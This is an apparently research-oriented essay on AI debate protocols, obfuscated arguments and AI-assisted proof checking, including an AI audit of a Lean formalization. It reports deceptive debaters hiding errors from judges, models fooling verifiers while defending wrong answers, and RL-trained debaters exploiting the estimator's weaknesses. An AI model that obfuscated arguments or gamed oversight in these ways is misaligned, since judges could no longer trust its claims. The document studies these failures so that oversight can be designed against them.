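1. The prover says whether the main claim is true, and the estimator gives a probability that it is. A random draw with that probability decides between "true" and "false", and the prover earns a small reward if the result matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
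3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw from these probabilities gives each subclaim a truth value, and the truth values imply an answer for the current claim. The prover gains if this answer differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 for it, until they reach the bottom.
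6. At the bottom, the judge settles the last claim. The prover gains or loses according to how far the estimator's probability was from the judge's answer, and in which direction.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The stakes rise by a fixed factor at each level, so the judge's answer at the end counts most. An estimator that lies about the main claim can either switch to the truth at some level, which earns the prover a reward for the inconsistency, or keep lying until the judge exposes it.

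For the tree of 1,024 claims, an honest estimator would give F a zero probability of being true. It would then predict that exactly one of the two subclaims is false, with a 50% chance for each, and keep splitting the probability this way at each level. At the bottom, each claim would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of being false. The prover can pick any of these claims, but it has no reason to call that probability too high or too low, so it expects no gain.

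### The theorem and its correction

The guarantee depends on how sensitive the argument is to small doubts about its parts. Suppose each subclaim has at most a chance ε of having the wrong truth value, and the errors may be related in any way. The argument is ρ-stable at that point if, for every ε,

P(the answer for the main claim changes) ≤ ρ × ε

Three other researchers found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper. In the July 2026 version, Theorem 6.1 has two parts.

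**Completeness.** Suppose the prover knows the correct answer to every subclaim that can come up, and the argument is ρ-stable throughout. Then the prover has an honest strategy that earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, against any estimator, however powerful. (The theorem lets these conditions fail on a small share γ of the questions, and the guarantee then holds on all but a share 2γ.)

**Soundness.** For every strategy of the prover there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average earnings to at most

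P(the prover's answer is correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η

Here η is a margin that can be as small as one likes, but a smaller margin requires a larger estimator. The estimator's size grows in proportion to q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η², where n is the length of the question in bits.

A prover that always lies therefore earns at most η, while an honest one can earn 1/ρ^(d+1). To tell them apart, η has to be smaller than 1/ρ^(d+1). Soundness doesn't require stability. If an argument is very unstable, a dishonest prover still can't gain from it, but an honest prover may be unable to win with it either.

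The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists, not how to get one. It constructs the estimator by correcting its probabilities wherever the prover could tell them from the truth, and each correction uses the true answers, which nobody has. In practice, training would have to find the estimator. The guarantee is also an average over many questions, so the verdict on any particular proof could still be wrong.

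The estimator also needs to know roughly what the prover knows. In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) summary of the work for the AI Alignment Forum, Irving agreed that a much stronger prover could make arguments that the estimator can't defend against. This is a serious gap if somebody plants an error on purpose, because that person knows where the error is.

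*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) has since closed this gap with a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. The prover states which subclaims are true. The opponent calculates ρ from the structure of the argument, and the prover loses immediately if ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, using weights from the same calculation. If the prover's claim is false, each pick has at least a 1/ρ chance of landing on a subclaim the prover got wrong. Over d levels, the opponent exposes the prover with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

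This holds for every question, whatever the prover knows and wherever it put the error. The opponent only needs to understand the structure of the argument.

### Proofs that need every step

Most proofs fail if any step fails. For a conclusion that needs all q of its subclaims, ρ equals q, which follows from two short observations:

- If each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being false, the union bound gives at most a chance qε that any of them is. So ρ is at most q.
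- Suppose exactly one of the q subclaims is false and it is equally likely to be any of them. Each subclaim then has only a 1/q chance of being false, but the conclusion fails with certainty. So ρ × 1/q must be at least 1, and ρ is at least q.

The worst case in the second observation is an obfuscated argument.

Suppose a correct proof has 1,024 steps. The prover splits it in half and keeps splitting the disputed half, reaching a single step after ten levels. Here ρ = q = 2 and d = 10, so the theorem guarantees the honest prover only 1/2^11, or 1/2048, while the last round alone can be worth up to 1.

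The reward is so small because a dishonest estimator can divide its stated doubt among the parts of a proof. Suppose it gives a correct proof only a 10% probability of being correct. It can stay consistent by assigning a 90% chance that exactly one half is wrong, or 45% for each half. The doubt about the chosen piece halves again at every level. By the time the judge confirms the last step, that doubt is below 0.1%, so the estimate for the step is nearly accurate even though the estimate for the whole proof was far off.

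An estimator precise enough for this difference to matter takes a great deal of work. With η at 1/2048, the factor 1/η² alone is over four million, and the whole expression comes to about 54 billion times n, ignoring a constant factor that the theorem doesn't specify. This is an upper bound, and an estimator that takes less work may exist, but the theorem gives no reason to prefer the debate to reading all 1,024 steps.

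The protocol of Li and colleagues takes less work to run, but it has the same basic problem. One run exposes a false proof of this length with probability 1/1,024, so a 99% chance of exposing it takes about 4,700 runs. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can learn human judgments only by asking for them. A checker that is wrong with probability at most ε needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d judgments, even with an honest opponent's help. For the 1,024-step proof and a 1% error rate, that is about 1,004 judgments. Cutting the proof into more pieces per level doesn't help, because q^d still equals the number of steps.

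Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, report a similar result for protocols with one prover and no opponent. If a conclusion depends on every answer in a long list, the verifier has to check them all. Their own protocols can rely on a few spot checks only if the conclusion still holds when a small share of the answers are wrong, or if the answers have a special algebraic structure.

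Barnes wrote in her comments on the Brown-Cohen and Irving summary that a stability requirement rules out arguments in which errors can add up, such as a proof that needs every step. She didn't think the protocol solved the original examples of obfuscated arguments. She added that she had always seen the problem as one of completeness. Ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated is an easy way to be safe, but it also throws out good arguments.

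Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could use Lean proofs for all mathematical subclaims and prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence. This avoids the lower bound because the bound is on the number of human judgments, and Lean's kernel checks proofs without any.

### Counting only the unchecked leaves

The suggestion doesn't cover the case where some of the mathematical subclaims have Lean proofs and others have only citations. The definition of stability seems to imply that if the conclusion needs all m cited leaves, ρ for the whole graph is m. The number of formal nodes doesn't affect ρ, because only the cited leaves can be in doubt.

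If the kernel has checked all but 4 of the 1,024 steps, two levels of splitting are enough, and the honest prover's guarantee rises from 1/2048 to 1/8. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, one run would expose a false conclusion with probability at least 1/4. Debate still saves no work here, since a judge who can settle one leaf could just read all four. The benefit comes from the kernel's checks, which reduce the number of leaves to four.

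The count is right only if the judge can settle each leaf directly. Debate theory assumes the judge can, but this usually isn't true of a literature input, which relies on a published proof with its own steps and citations. If each of 16 cited theorems has a proof with 1,000 unchecked steps, the argument has 16,000 steps that could be wrong, not 16. The RSA-2048 argument defeats every judge even though its ρ is only 2.

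Redundant support is another way to get a smaller ρ. Suppose m leaves all play the same role, and the conclusion fails only if at least s of them are false. If each leaf has a chance ε of being false, the average number of false leaves is mε, so the chance of s or more is at most mε/s. This makes ρ equal to m/s. The examples with 99 papers are from Li and colleagues:

| What the conclusion needs | ρ |
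|---|---|
| All of 20 leaves | 20 |
| Either of two separate proofs with 10 leaves each | 10 |
| A majority of 99 papers, of which 50 support it | 50 |
| A majority of 99 papers, of which 66 support it | about 4 |

Mathematical proofs rarely look like the last row. A theorem may have two proofs, but it seldom has 20 lemmas of which any ten are enough to prove it. A single proof with 10 leaves has a ρ of 10. Adding a second proof of the same length doesn't lower ρ, because the definition allows for the worst case, in which the two proofs always fail together.

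A second proof is very valuable if it fails independently of the first. Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly find that a voting method can make an unstable argument stable if each claim has enough independent evidence. Their protocol doesn't check independence, so somebody has to establish it another way. For two proofs of a theorem, that would mean at least checking that they don't cite the same sources.

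### Completing the argument

Full formalization works for a reason unrelated to ρ. If a leaf is true and has a proof, somebody can in principle write that proof in Lean, which removes the leaf. Nobody can do this for a false leaf, as long as Lean's logic is consistent and its kernel is correct. Completion therefore separates true arguments from those with a false leaf, so a judge who insists on it doesn't need to know where the flaw is.

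Asking for part of the missing work may sometimes be enough. Suppose the judge waits until the author has committed to the argument, then picks one leaf at random and asks for a Lean proof of it. An author who planted one false lemma among 20 leaves and can prove the other 19 fails this test only one time in 20.

Someone who writes an obfuscated argument would probably fail this test nearly every time. Of the 1,024 claims in the tree, 1,023 are true, but proving any of them would require learning something about statements chosen because nobody could settle them. Similarly, a proof of either RSA-2048 leaf would reveal which range contains the smaller prime.

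An honest author might fail this test too. The doubly-efficient protocol has the same weakness, since it only covers problems for which somebody can produce the full argument. Barnes and Christiano think that this excludes a lot, because experts are often right to be 90% confident in an answer even when they couldn't write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step. For example, a mathematician who cites a theorem from another field may have good reasons to trust it but be unable to prove it. The completeness half of Theorem 6.1 doesn't help this mathematician either, because it requires a prover who knows the answer to every subclaim.

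Sometimes the author understands the cited proof but lacks the means to formalize it, as in the work on the LeBrun–Salamon conjecture. In other cases the leaf is false as stated but easy to repair, like the three nodes in the Taylor's theorem blueprint. A leaf could also be true but impossible to prove from Lean's axioms, though this is unlikely for a theorem with a correct published proof.

A rule that accepts only complete arguments excludes false ones, but for now it also excludes many true ones. Better AI provers will complete more of the true arguments, so the rule will exclude fewer of them, but they won't help anyone complete an argument that depends on a false leaf.

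## Experiments in which people and models look for a hidden error

Debate relies on somebody finding the flawed step, or at least recognizing it when an opponent points to it. Experiments since 2020 suggest that AI models are fairly good at judging a specific objection to a proof but miss many more errors when they have to search for them, especially in research mathematics.

### Human debates about physics

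The debaters and judges in Barnes and Christiano's experiments were all people, including members of the research team and paid contractors. They debated physics questions about such things as icebergs, a train on a circular track, or a ball on a string. An honest debater defended the right answer against a dishonest debater who defended a wrong one. Geoffrey Irving and others had raised the general problem of obfuscated arguments years earlier, and the new finding was that people could exploit it in ordinary language.

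At first, dishonest debaters could avoid defeat through evasion and ambiguous wording, so the team gave the debates a fixed, recursive structure. In each round, both debaters answer a set of subquestions, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. This produces an argument tree, in which the answers to a question's subquestions must together imply the answer to that question.

The structure dealt with evasion but not obfuscation. Even near the top of a dishonest debater's argument tree, it was unclear which half contained the error. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could build one of these trees for every physics question they had been studying. They published example trees but no win rates, so it is hard to say how often the tactic worked.

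Honest arguments were hard to judge too. Two honest trees had about 30 nodes each, with less than half of each tree expanded. In the leaf where the debaters disagreed most, the honest debater was about 100% confident and the dishonest debater about 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. A judge who is 95% sure of a leaf is closer to the dishonest debater's 96%. These small doubts add up. If each of 30 independent leaves has a 4% chance of being false, there is a 71% chance that at least one of them is false.

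An obfuscated tree can end up with doubts of about the same size. Suppose its author keeps adding plausible subclaims that nobody can settle, as in the tree of 1,024 claims. After five rounds there are 32 claims, and the opponent can only say that each has a 3% chance of being the false one. To the judge, this looks much like an honest tree in which a dishonest opponent alleges a 4% doubt.

A proof assistant's kernel would reject any node that doesn't follow from its children, so the judge would need to be 99% confident only about the leaves.

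Debate probably looks harder when tested on physics questions than it would on mathematics. In one honest tree, about three icebergs, the honest debater expected to lose if the judge looked at a particular node, because they hadn't thought enough about which Wikipedia quotations could support it. A mathematical leaf has a precise statement that one counterexample can refute, but this precision doesn't help when nobody can prove or refute the leaf.

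### Locating the wrong step in a written proof

Later experiments tested error-finding in mathematics directly. In 2024, language models often couldn't find reasoning errors that they could correct once told the location. Newer models do much better, but they are still better at recognizing that a proof is wrong than at locating the error.

In *FaithSieve*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to find the first wrong step in proofs written by GPT-4o, an older model. Experts had marked the first error, if any, in proofs for 350 olympiad problems and 200 university-level problems. GPT-5.4 correctly judged whether the proof was valid for 88% of the olympiad problems, but it got both the verdict and the location right for only 72%. In 56 of the 350 proofs, it rightly rejected the proof but picked the wrong step as the first error. For the university-level problems, it got the verdict right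 for 87% and both the verdict and the location right for 75%.

The FaithSieve tool breaks a proof into small steps, translates suspicious ones into Lean, and tries to prove or refute them. This raised GPT-5.4's accuracy in locating errors from 72% to 81% on the olympiad problems. The tool helps only if Lean checks the step that the proof takes. If a proof goes from a to b and then from b to c, a strong prover might prove directly that a implies c, and so miss an error at b. The Lean statement also has to match the prose. When Wang and colleagues loosened their check for this match, accuracy fell to 71%, slightly worse than GPT-5.4 without Lean.

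*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used harder material, 888 AI-written proofs for undergraduate and doctoral-level problems. Experts marked fatal errors separately from easily repaired slips. Each model had to decide whether a proof was valid and explain why. Another AI model compared the explanation with the experts' notes, and its verdicts agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time.

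| Model | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for the right reason | Sound proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71% | 56% | 22% |
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 73% | 55% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49% | 39% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38% | 35% | 4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39% | 32% | 5% |

The models that caught the most errors also rejected about a fifth of the sound proofs, and the lenient models accepted most of the flawed ones. Kong and colleagues left out proofs that were trivial to judge, so the models probably do better on ordinary proofs. Stronger models are now available.

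For partly formalized proofs, the kind of error matters as much as the error rate. Of the 112 flawed proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted in an error analysis, 74 contained reasoning errors and 25 had structural errors, such as an incomplete argument. Only one had an unsupported premise or a misapplied theorem. This is encouraging, because the kernel catches unjustified steps and incomplete arguments. But the reasoning errors also include false mathematical claims, which an author could turn into leaves. Coursework mostly relies on textbook theorems, so it is a poor test of how well models check citations to specialist papers.

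### Longer and harder proofs

In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how proof length affects models' ability to find errors. They planted an error in real proofs of short, medium and long length by picking a random line and slightly changing its meaning, for example by reversing an inequality or altering a quantifier. The models then had to say whether the proof was correct and, if not, which line was wrong. Accuracy dropped sharply as the proofs got longer. The models also made mistakes on unaltered proofs, partly because the collection was noisy, so the planted errors don't account for the whole drop.

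The reasoning models in this experiment, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, are old, and newer ones can probably handle longer proofs. An error inserted into an existing proof may also be easier to find than a natural one, because the rest of the proof was written for the original line and the altered line often clashes with its neighbours. An author who honestly believes a false lemma, or includes one on purpose, will write the rest of the proof to fit it.

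*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* reports tests of GPT-5.4 mini on natural errors. The model found about 90% of the wrong steps in 200 AI-written competition proofs, but about 60% of the known errors in research papers. The papers are longer and more advanced, and their authors had missed the errors, so this comparison can't separate the effect of length from the effect of subtlety.

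The same researchers tested whether the stronger GPT-5.5 could find errors in AI-written proofs from First Proof, a project that gives AI systems unpublished research problems. According to *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), 30 expert referees graded the solutions, mostly at a two-day meeting. Two or three referees read each solution without knowing which system had written it. The test used 16 proofs on which the referees agreed. Of these, 3 were correct and 13 contained a total of 24 errors.

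GPT-5.5 found 54% of these errors in a single run when it read the proofs directly, and repeating the run added almost nothing. When it first rewrote each proof as self-contained blocks and checked them separately, it found 66% in one run and 71% with more runs. About a quarter of its objections in a single run matched nothing the referees reported. One error the referees reported was an incorrect definition of a concept from the literature, a kind of error that Lean's kernel wouldn't catch.

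Detection rates are hard to compare when false-alarm rates differ, so Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) held the false-alarm rate fixed in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. They compared ordinary voting, in which a model judges the whole proof 16 times, with their tool OSVerify. In OSVerify, a model searches the proof and its parts for possible errors, then judges each reported error separately. The table gives the share of flawed proofs that each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of sound proofs.

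| Proofs | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Olympiad and Putnam, another collection | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| Research problems from First Proof | 36% | 58% | 62% |

All the figures are for gpt-oss-120b, a fairly weak model that Nie and colleagues chose because they wanted problems beyond its ability. They set the rejection thresholds on the same proofs, so the figures are somewhat optimistic. Both versions of OSVerify did worst on research problems. Voting did almost as badly on one of the competition sets, so the level of the mathematics can't be the only factor.

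In the experiment by Kong and colleagues, harder problems didn't lower detection. On 91 proofs for doctoral-level problems, GPT-5.5 rejected 64% of the flawed proofs for the right reason, up from 55% overall, but accepted only 53% of the sound ones, down from 79%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro changed in the same direction. Anyone using such a model on advanced mathematics would therefore need experts to sort through many false alarms.

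### Strict and lenient graders

AI graders come close to human graders on competition problems. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) compared six models' grades with human grades on olympiad-level proofs. The models' balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on sound and flawed proofs, ranged from 77% to 88%. For comparison, *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) cites about 90% agreement for pass-or-fail grading in mathematics competitions.

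A prompt that demanded strict step-by-step checking led models to reject many correct proofs, and lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%. When models accepted flawed proofs, they often either repeated the flawed reasoning and approved it, or supplied the missing argument themselves without mentioning the gap. A reader who fills gaps in this way is a poor check on a literature input, which may be false only because it lacks a trivial assumption.

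Naik and colleagues then had an AI agent write 12 prompts, each asking for a different kind of check. With these prompts, gpt-oss-120b found 137 of 140 known errors. The strictest prompt alone found only 108, so using different prompts accounted for much of the gain. The agent had tuned the prompts on the same 140 proofs. Some prompts rejected as many as 37% of correct proofs, which is too many for a grader but may be acceptable to someone looking for a false lemma, if an expert has time to review the objections.

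Many false alarms occur because mathematicians leave things unstated. In the error analysis by Kong and colleagues, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 sound proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example about omissions that are normal in the field. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), which tested 21 proofs, also found that models mistake unstated conventions for errors. Formal nodes avoid this problem because Lean requires the author to state everything, but leaves stated only in prose still have it.

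Other changes to the grading process have often reduced one kind of mistake and increased the other. An AI-assisted pipeline in *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) cut false positives on prose proofs by a factor of up to 2.5, but it increased false negatives and didn't improve overall agreement with human graders. For computer code used in proofs, it raised agreement from 54% to 63%. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found a similar trade-off in voting. Requiring a unanimous vote instead of a majority makes an accepted proof more likely to be correct, but it also rejects more correct proofs.

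### Confirming an error that somebody has found

Nie and colleagues built OSVerify on the idea that checking a stated error is easier than finding one. They tested this on the First Proof problems with gpt-oss-120b, using a standard score that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking. The model scored 0.68 at telling flawed proofs from sound ones. When given the proof and a description of a supposed error, it scored 0.90 at telling real, serious errors from minor or imaginary ones.

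This is encouraging for debate, in which an opponent's job is to describe the error, and even more so for partly formalized proofs. The opponent still has to find a counterexample to a leaf, but can then often write it in Lean and settle the dispute by having the kernel check it.

Natural errors in important papers can survive extensive searching. Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify with frontier models on 11 OpenAI preprints, each about a central problem in its field, and found nontrivial mistakes in all 11, which experts confirmed. The main conclusions held after revisions. OSVerify also found a mistake in an early version of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 50 years. Human readers and 12 rounds of AI review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro had missed it.

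*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on using AI agents in economic theory, warns that its own checks could miss a flawed lemma if both the writer and the verifier accept it.

### Debates between models

Several experiments have tested whether an opponent helps a judge who is weaker than the debaters. Li and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 as some evidence that debate helps certain limited AI judges. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested newer models on code, logic and mathematics, comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues unopposed for an answer. Debate did better only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. It worked, for example, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the debater and Opus 4.5 as the judge.

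Debate may help human judges more than weak AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), two AI debaters argued for opposing statements over three rounds, and neither was allowed to concede. The debates led people to correct their judgments but didn't have this effect on weaker AI models. For literature inputs, this suggests that a specialist should judge the debate, at least until AI judges improve.

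Prover-estimator debate, the protocol designed to remove the incentive for obfuscation, did badly in its only reported trial. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models in the two roles, with the rewards the protocol prescribes. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses, or into a stalemate that gave the judge no information, instead of learning the honest strategies.

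This doesn't contradict the theorem by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, which shows that a good estimator exists but not how to train one. A larger model or a better training method might succeed. But the protocol is hard to rely on for checking leaves until somebody gets it to work.

Deliberate deception by a well-informed author has been fairly easy to resist, at least on short science questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a test on difficult multiple-choice questions in which one model knew the right answer but had to defend a wrong one for up to 12 rounds. The model acting as verifier accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs. This rose to 18 when the deceiver was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence, but the difference could easily be chance.

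A verifier on such questions can probably work out many of the answers without help, and the arguments are short. A deceiver who knows the right answer may also know which of its own statements is false, so good questions can expose an inconsistency. Questioning reveals much less when the argument is obfuscated, because whoever wrote it doesn't know where the error is either.

The 2020 physics debates are still the closest of these experiments to that situation. A mathematical version would need false leaves that the experimenters can identify and the debaters can't. Experimenters could multiply two secret primes and reuse the RSA-2048 argument, but the result would be predictable because factoring is so hard. Plausible lemmas from current research, for which the experimenters hold an unpublished proof or counterexample, would be more informative. A debater could then build Lean-checked conditional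 proofs on these lemmas. The experimenters would measure how often an opponent of equal ability picks out the false lemma and how often it objects to a true one.

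## Formalizations that assume cited results

Literature inputs are usually correct and few people can check them, so experiments with planted or graded errors reveal little about them. The Lean formalization of the LeBrun–Salamon proof is a more direct test. An audit found that two of its literature inputs were wrong.

### The theorem and the decision to assume results

A quaternionic Kähler manifold is a curved space whose dimension is a multiple of four and whose geometry is compatible with the quaternions, a number system that extends the complex numbers. Daura Serrano and colleagues prove that every connected, complete space of this kind with positive scalar curvature and at most 56 dimensions is, up to scale, one of the symmetric examples called Wolf spaces. Earlier work had proved this only up to dimension 16.

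The proof takes a hypothetical counterexample of the smallest possible dimension and shows, by separate arguments, that its symmetry group has at most three dimensions and more than three. The second argument writes the group's dimension minus a constant as an integral and proves that the integral is positive. In dimension 56, the group would need at least 18 dimensions. In the two highest cases, the positive pieces have coefficients with up to about sixty digits. A short Python program confirms those identities in exact arithmetic but does not check the geometry.

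The team wanted more assurance than authors normally get from rereading their own work. They didn't have the resources for a full formalization, because Mathlib lacks much of the geometry that the paper cites. The obstacle was only one of resources, since other people have formalized very large pieces of geometry. *A Lean Formalization of the Hamilton–Perelman Proof of the Three-Dimensional Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) describes one such project, which saved work by adapting code from several others.

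Daura Serrano and colleagues required each result they assumed from the literature to be an accepted fact from a specific paper and to appear as a hypothesis of the final theorem. The file also had to compile with only Lean's three standard axioms. AI agents wrote the Lean code, and these rules made assumptions hard to hide, because an agent that needed an extra result could not assume it without changing the theorem's statement.

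The formalization also has a narrower target, since the Lean theorem concludes only that the manifold is symmetric. Joseph Wolf's classification from the 1960s identifies the symmetric ones as Wolf spaces. It is in effect another input from the literature, and it appears only in the prose.

The finished project has 240,000 lines and relies on 17 inputs. One input matters only for dimensions 52 and 56. It probably concerns Hodge–Riemann positivity, a fact about integrals of squares that the paper needs only in those two cases. Another, a theorem of Nigel Hitchin, applies only in dimension 4. An error in dimension 4 could still affect higher dimensions, because the paper's smallest-counterexample argument assumes that all lower dimensions are settled.

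### The audit of 48 inputs

The agent that audited the original 48 inputs ran on GPT-6 Astra. It could either refute an input or prove the conjecture in quaternionic dimension 15 (ordinary dimension 60), a proof that should have been out of reach.

Different kinds of readers would have missed the two errors the agent found. Anyone who compared the Lean code with the literature would have approved the input that copied a wrong published statement. A specialist who knew the published theorem was true but didn't read the Lean version closely would have approved the input that didn't match its source.

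The team repaired both quickly and the main theorem still held, so the proof presumably needed only weaker versions that are true. This is a common reason a false leaf is harmless. It is also a good reason to state each input as weakly as the proof allows, since a weaker statement has fewer ways to be wrong.

The attempt on dimension 15 failed while both false inputs were still in the list. On its own, that test would have revealed no problem with a set of hypotheses that could not all be true. Only the search for counterexamples to individual statements succeeded.

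Nobody knows how many errors the agent missed. If it caught 60% of them, the rate used earlier for spot checks, then finding two suggests that there were originally about three, with one still undetected. GPT-6 Astra is stronger than the models behind that rate and had hours to work, so it may well have missed none. If a second audit by a different model found only the same two errors in the original list of 48, that would be good evidence that the list contained few others.

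### What removing an input shows

The team then cut the list from 48 inputs to 17 by proving the others in Lean. Once an input has a formal proof, it is no longer an assumption of the final theorem, so it doesn't matter whether its Lean statement matched the source.

If each input independently has an illustrative 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 38% for 48 inputs and 16% for 17. The real improvement may be smaller, because false inputs tend to be the ones left unproved. Any error the audit missed is probably still among the 17, though it is now easier to find.

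Because the new proofs can also use the remaining inputs, each removal shows only that the removed statement follows from Mathlib and those inputs. If two of those inputs contradicted each other, every statement would follow from them, including false ones. Daura Serrano and colleagues reply that the proofs used natural reasoning, and that the agent writing them did not flag a problem. A proof that exploits a contradiction does usually look strange, because it doesn't use the ideas its conclusion is about.

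Removing inputs by proving them also tests the project's definitions. If the Lean definition of a twistor space, an auxiliary space used in the proof, were slightly wrong, some standard theorem about twistor spaces would probably be false in Lean, and the attempt to prove it would fail. Around thirty such proofs succeeded. But the test doesn't work if a definition is so strict that no object satisfies it, because every general statement about such objects is then provable.

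### Where a flaw could still hide

Some of the remaining inputs are derived from the cited papers rather than quoted from them. The team allowed an input to be something that a specialist could derive from a paper, possibly by combining several ingredients in a short prose proof. This can save a lot of work, since the derived version may be easy to state in Lean when the original would need new definitions. But neither Lean nor the referees of the cited paper have checked the prose proof, so someone who reviews the 17 inputs has to evaluate some mathematical arguments as well as compare statements. The team calls this review tedious but manageable.

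They don't say the same of the definitions. The project adds about 500 definitions to Mathlib's, and the inputs and the final theorem use them. GPT-6 Astra reviewed a sample of 50 and classified seven as needing deep review. The team estimates that 40 to 50 of the 500 would take significant work to verify. Scaling up the sample gives 70, but with a sample this small, anything from about 35 to 130 is plausible, so the team's estimate is possible but a little optimistic.

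The number of inputs thus understates how much a reader has to trust. If each of 17 inputs and 50 difficult definitions has the same illustrative 1% chance of a fault, the chance of at least one fault is 49%, compared with 16% for the inputs alone. Many faulty definitions would do no harm, but a reader can't tell which ones without working through them.

The team also never constructed an example of the manifolds in Lean. If their definition accidentally excluded every manifold, the theorem would be vacuously true. They consider building the Wolf spaces in Lean one of their most important next steps, ahead of reducing the number of inputs, but expect to work on it slowly and at low priority.

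Even that would not rule out a Lean definition so narrow that only symmetric spaces satisfy it. The Wolf spaces would still pass, but the theorem would be nearly empty, because its conclusion is that every manifold of a certain kind is symmetric. Normally one would test for this with a non-symmetric example, but nobody knows of one, and if the theorem is true, none exist up to dimension 56.

| Check | Source is wrong | Input doesn't match source | Nothing satisfies the definition | Only symmetric spaces satisfy it |
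|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the input with its source | No | Yes | No | No |
| Look for a counterexample to the input | Yes | If the Lean version is false | No | No |
| Prove the input in Lean | Yes | Makes the mismatch harmless | No | No |
| Try to prove dimension 60 | If the error is easy to exploit | If the error is easy to exploit | Yes | Yes |
| Construct a Wolf space | If the input fails for that space | If the input fails for that space | Yes | No |

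*Which checks could expose which flaws, assuming a competent checker.*

The attempt on dimension 60 is more useful here than it was in the audit. It did not reveal either false input, but it is the only check in the table that could expose a definition that is too narrow. Such a definition would probably make the conjecture easy to prove in every dimension, and an agent that spent hours trying to prove it in dimension 60 might well have noticed.

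### Testing the team's assessment

Daura Serrano and colleagues trust the formalization as much as their informal proof, partly because of the audit and because its deductions look normal. They also read the formal statements of the main results and spot-checked the inputs, and found no further problems. In addition, an automated comparison found small errors in the manuscript, which they would not expect if the formal theory were empty.

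That last reason depends on what the errors were. A wrong coefficient in a polynomial would show up even if the geometric definitions excluded everything, because the polynomial calculation doesn't depend on them. An error in a geometric argument would be better evidence.

Several of the checks also relied on the same model. GPT-6 Astra was one of the two main models the team used to develop the proof. It then carried out the audit, raised no objection to the removal proofs, and reviewed the sample of definitions. If it misunderstands something about, say, contact geometry, the same mistake could pass all of these checks. The human reading is more independent, but it covered only part of the material.

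The formal and informal proofs can also fail together. Both rely on published geometry, and if they rely on the same false theorem, neither is evidence for the other. The team allows for this in their overall conclusion, where they describe the formalization as a complement to their own analysis and as strong evidence that the arguments they add to the literature lead to the main results. This narrower claim seems right, because the kernel has checked a long chain of new reasoning, where an unpublished proof is most likely to go wrong, but not the older results at the start of the chain.

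The Lean project also supports the theorem better than it supports the paper's intermediate results, some of which it replaces with weaker or different ones. For example, the paper's first major theorem is that the symmetry group of a smallest counterexample has rank at most one. The formalization does not establish this in every dimension because its own proof doesn't need it. Someone who wants to use that theorem elsewhere would have to rely on the paper's prose proof.

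None of this looks like an obfuscated argument. Nobody chose the inputs because they were hard to settle, and each has a published proof that a specialist can read. An agent found two errors in a few hours because it could investigate each statement separately. The same audit would have found nothing if the inputs had been like the RSA-2048 leaves.

### Formal Papers

A careful audit of 48 inputs is possible for one theorem, but Google DeepMind's new formalization collection raises the same problem for tens of thousands of papers. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (2026) reports that the first repositories appeared on 2 December and that an outside survey three days later counted 27,939 papers in mathematics and computer science. *Google DeepMind obrací role a nechává AI prověřovat lidskou matematiku*, by the contributor miho on the Czech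 site Root.cz, gives a lower count of 25,031 and reports that 90% of the papers date from 2021 to 2026.

Gemini 4 did much of the work autonomously. According to 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), a Chinese technology report, the collection has nearly 240,000 Lean files, which is about the number of lines in the LeBrun–Salamon project. A person who checked one paper a day would need 76 years to check them all.

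If a paper relies on a known result that has no formal proof in the available libraries, the project adds that result as an axiom, which it calls a megatheorem. The project records the megatheorems each paper depends on in that paper's metadata and has a ledger of them on its website. A proof that uses a megatheorem is therefore a conditional formalization, even though it contains no "sorry".

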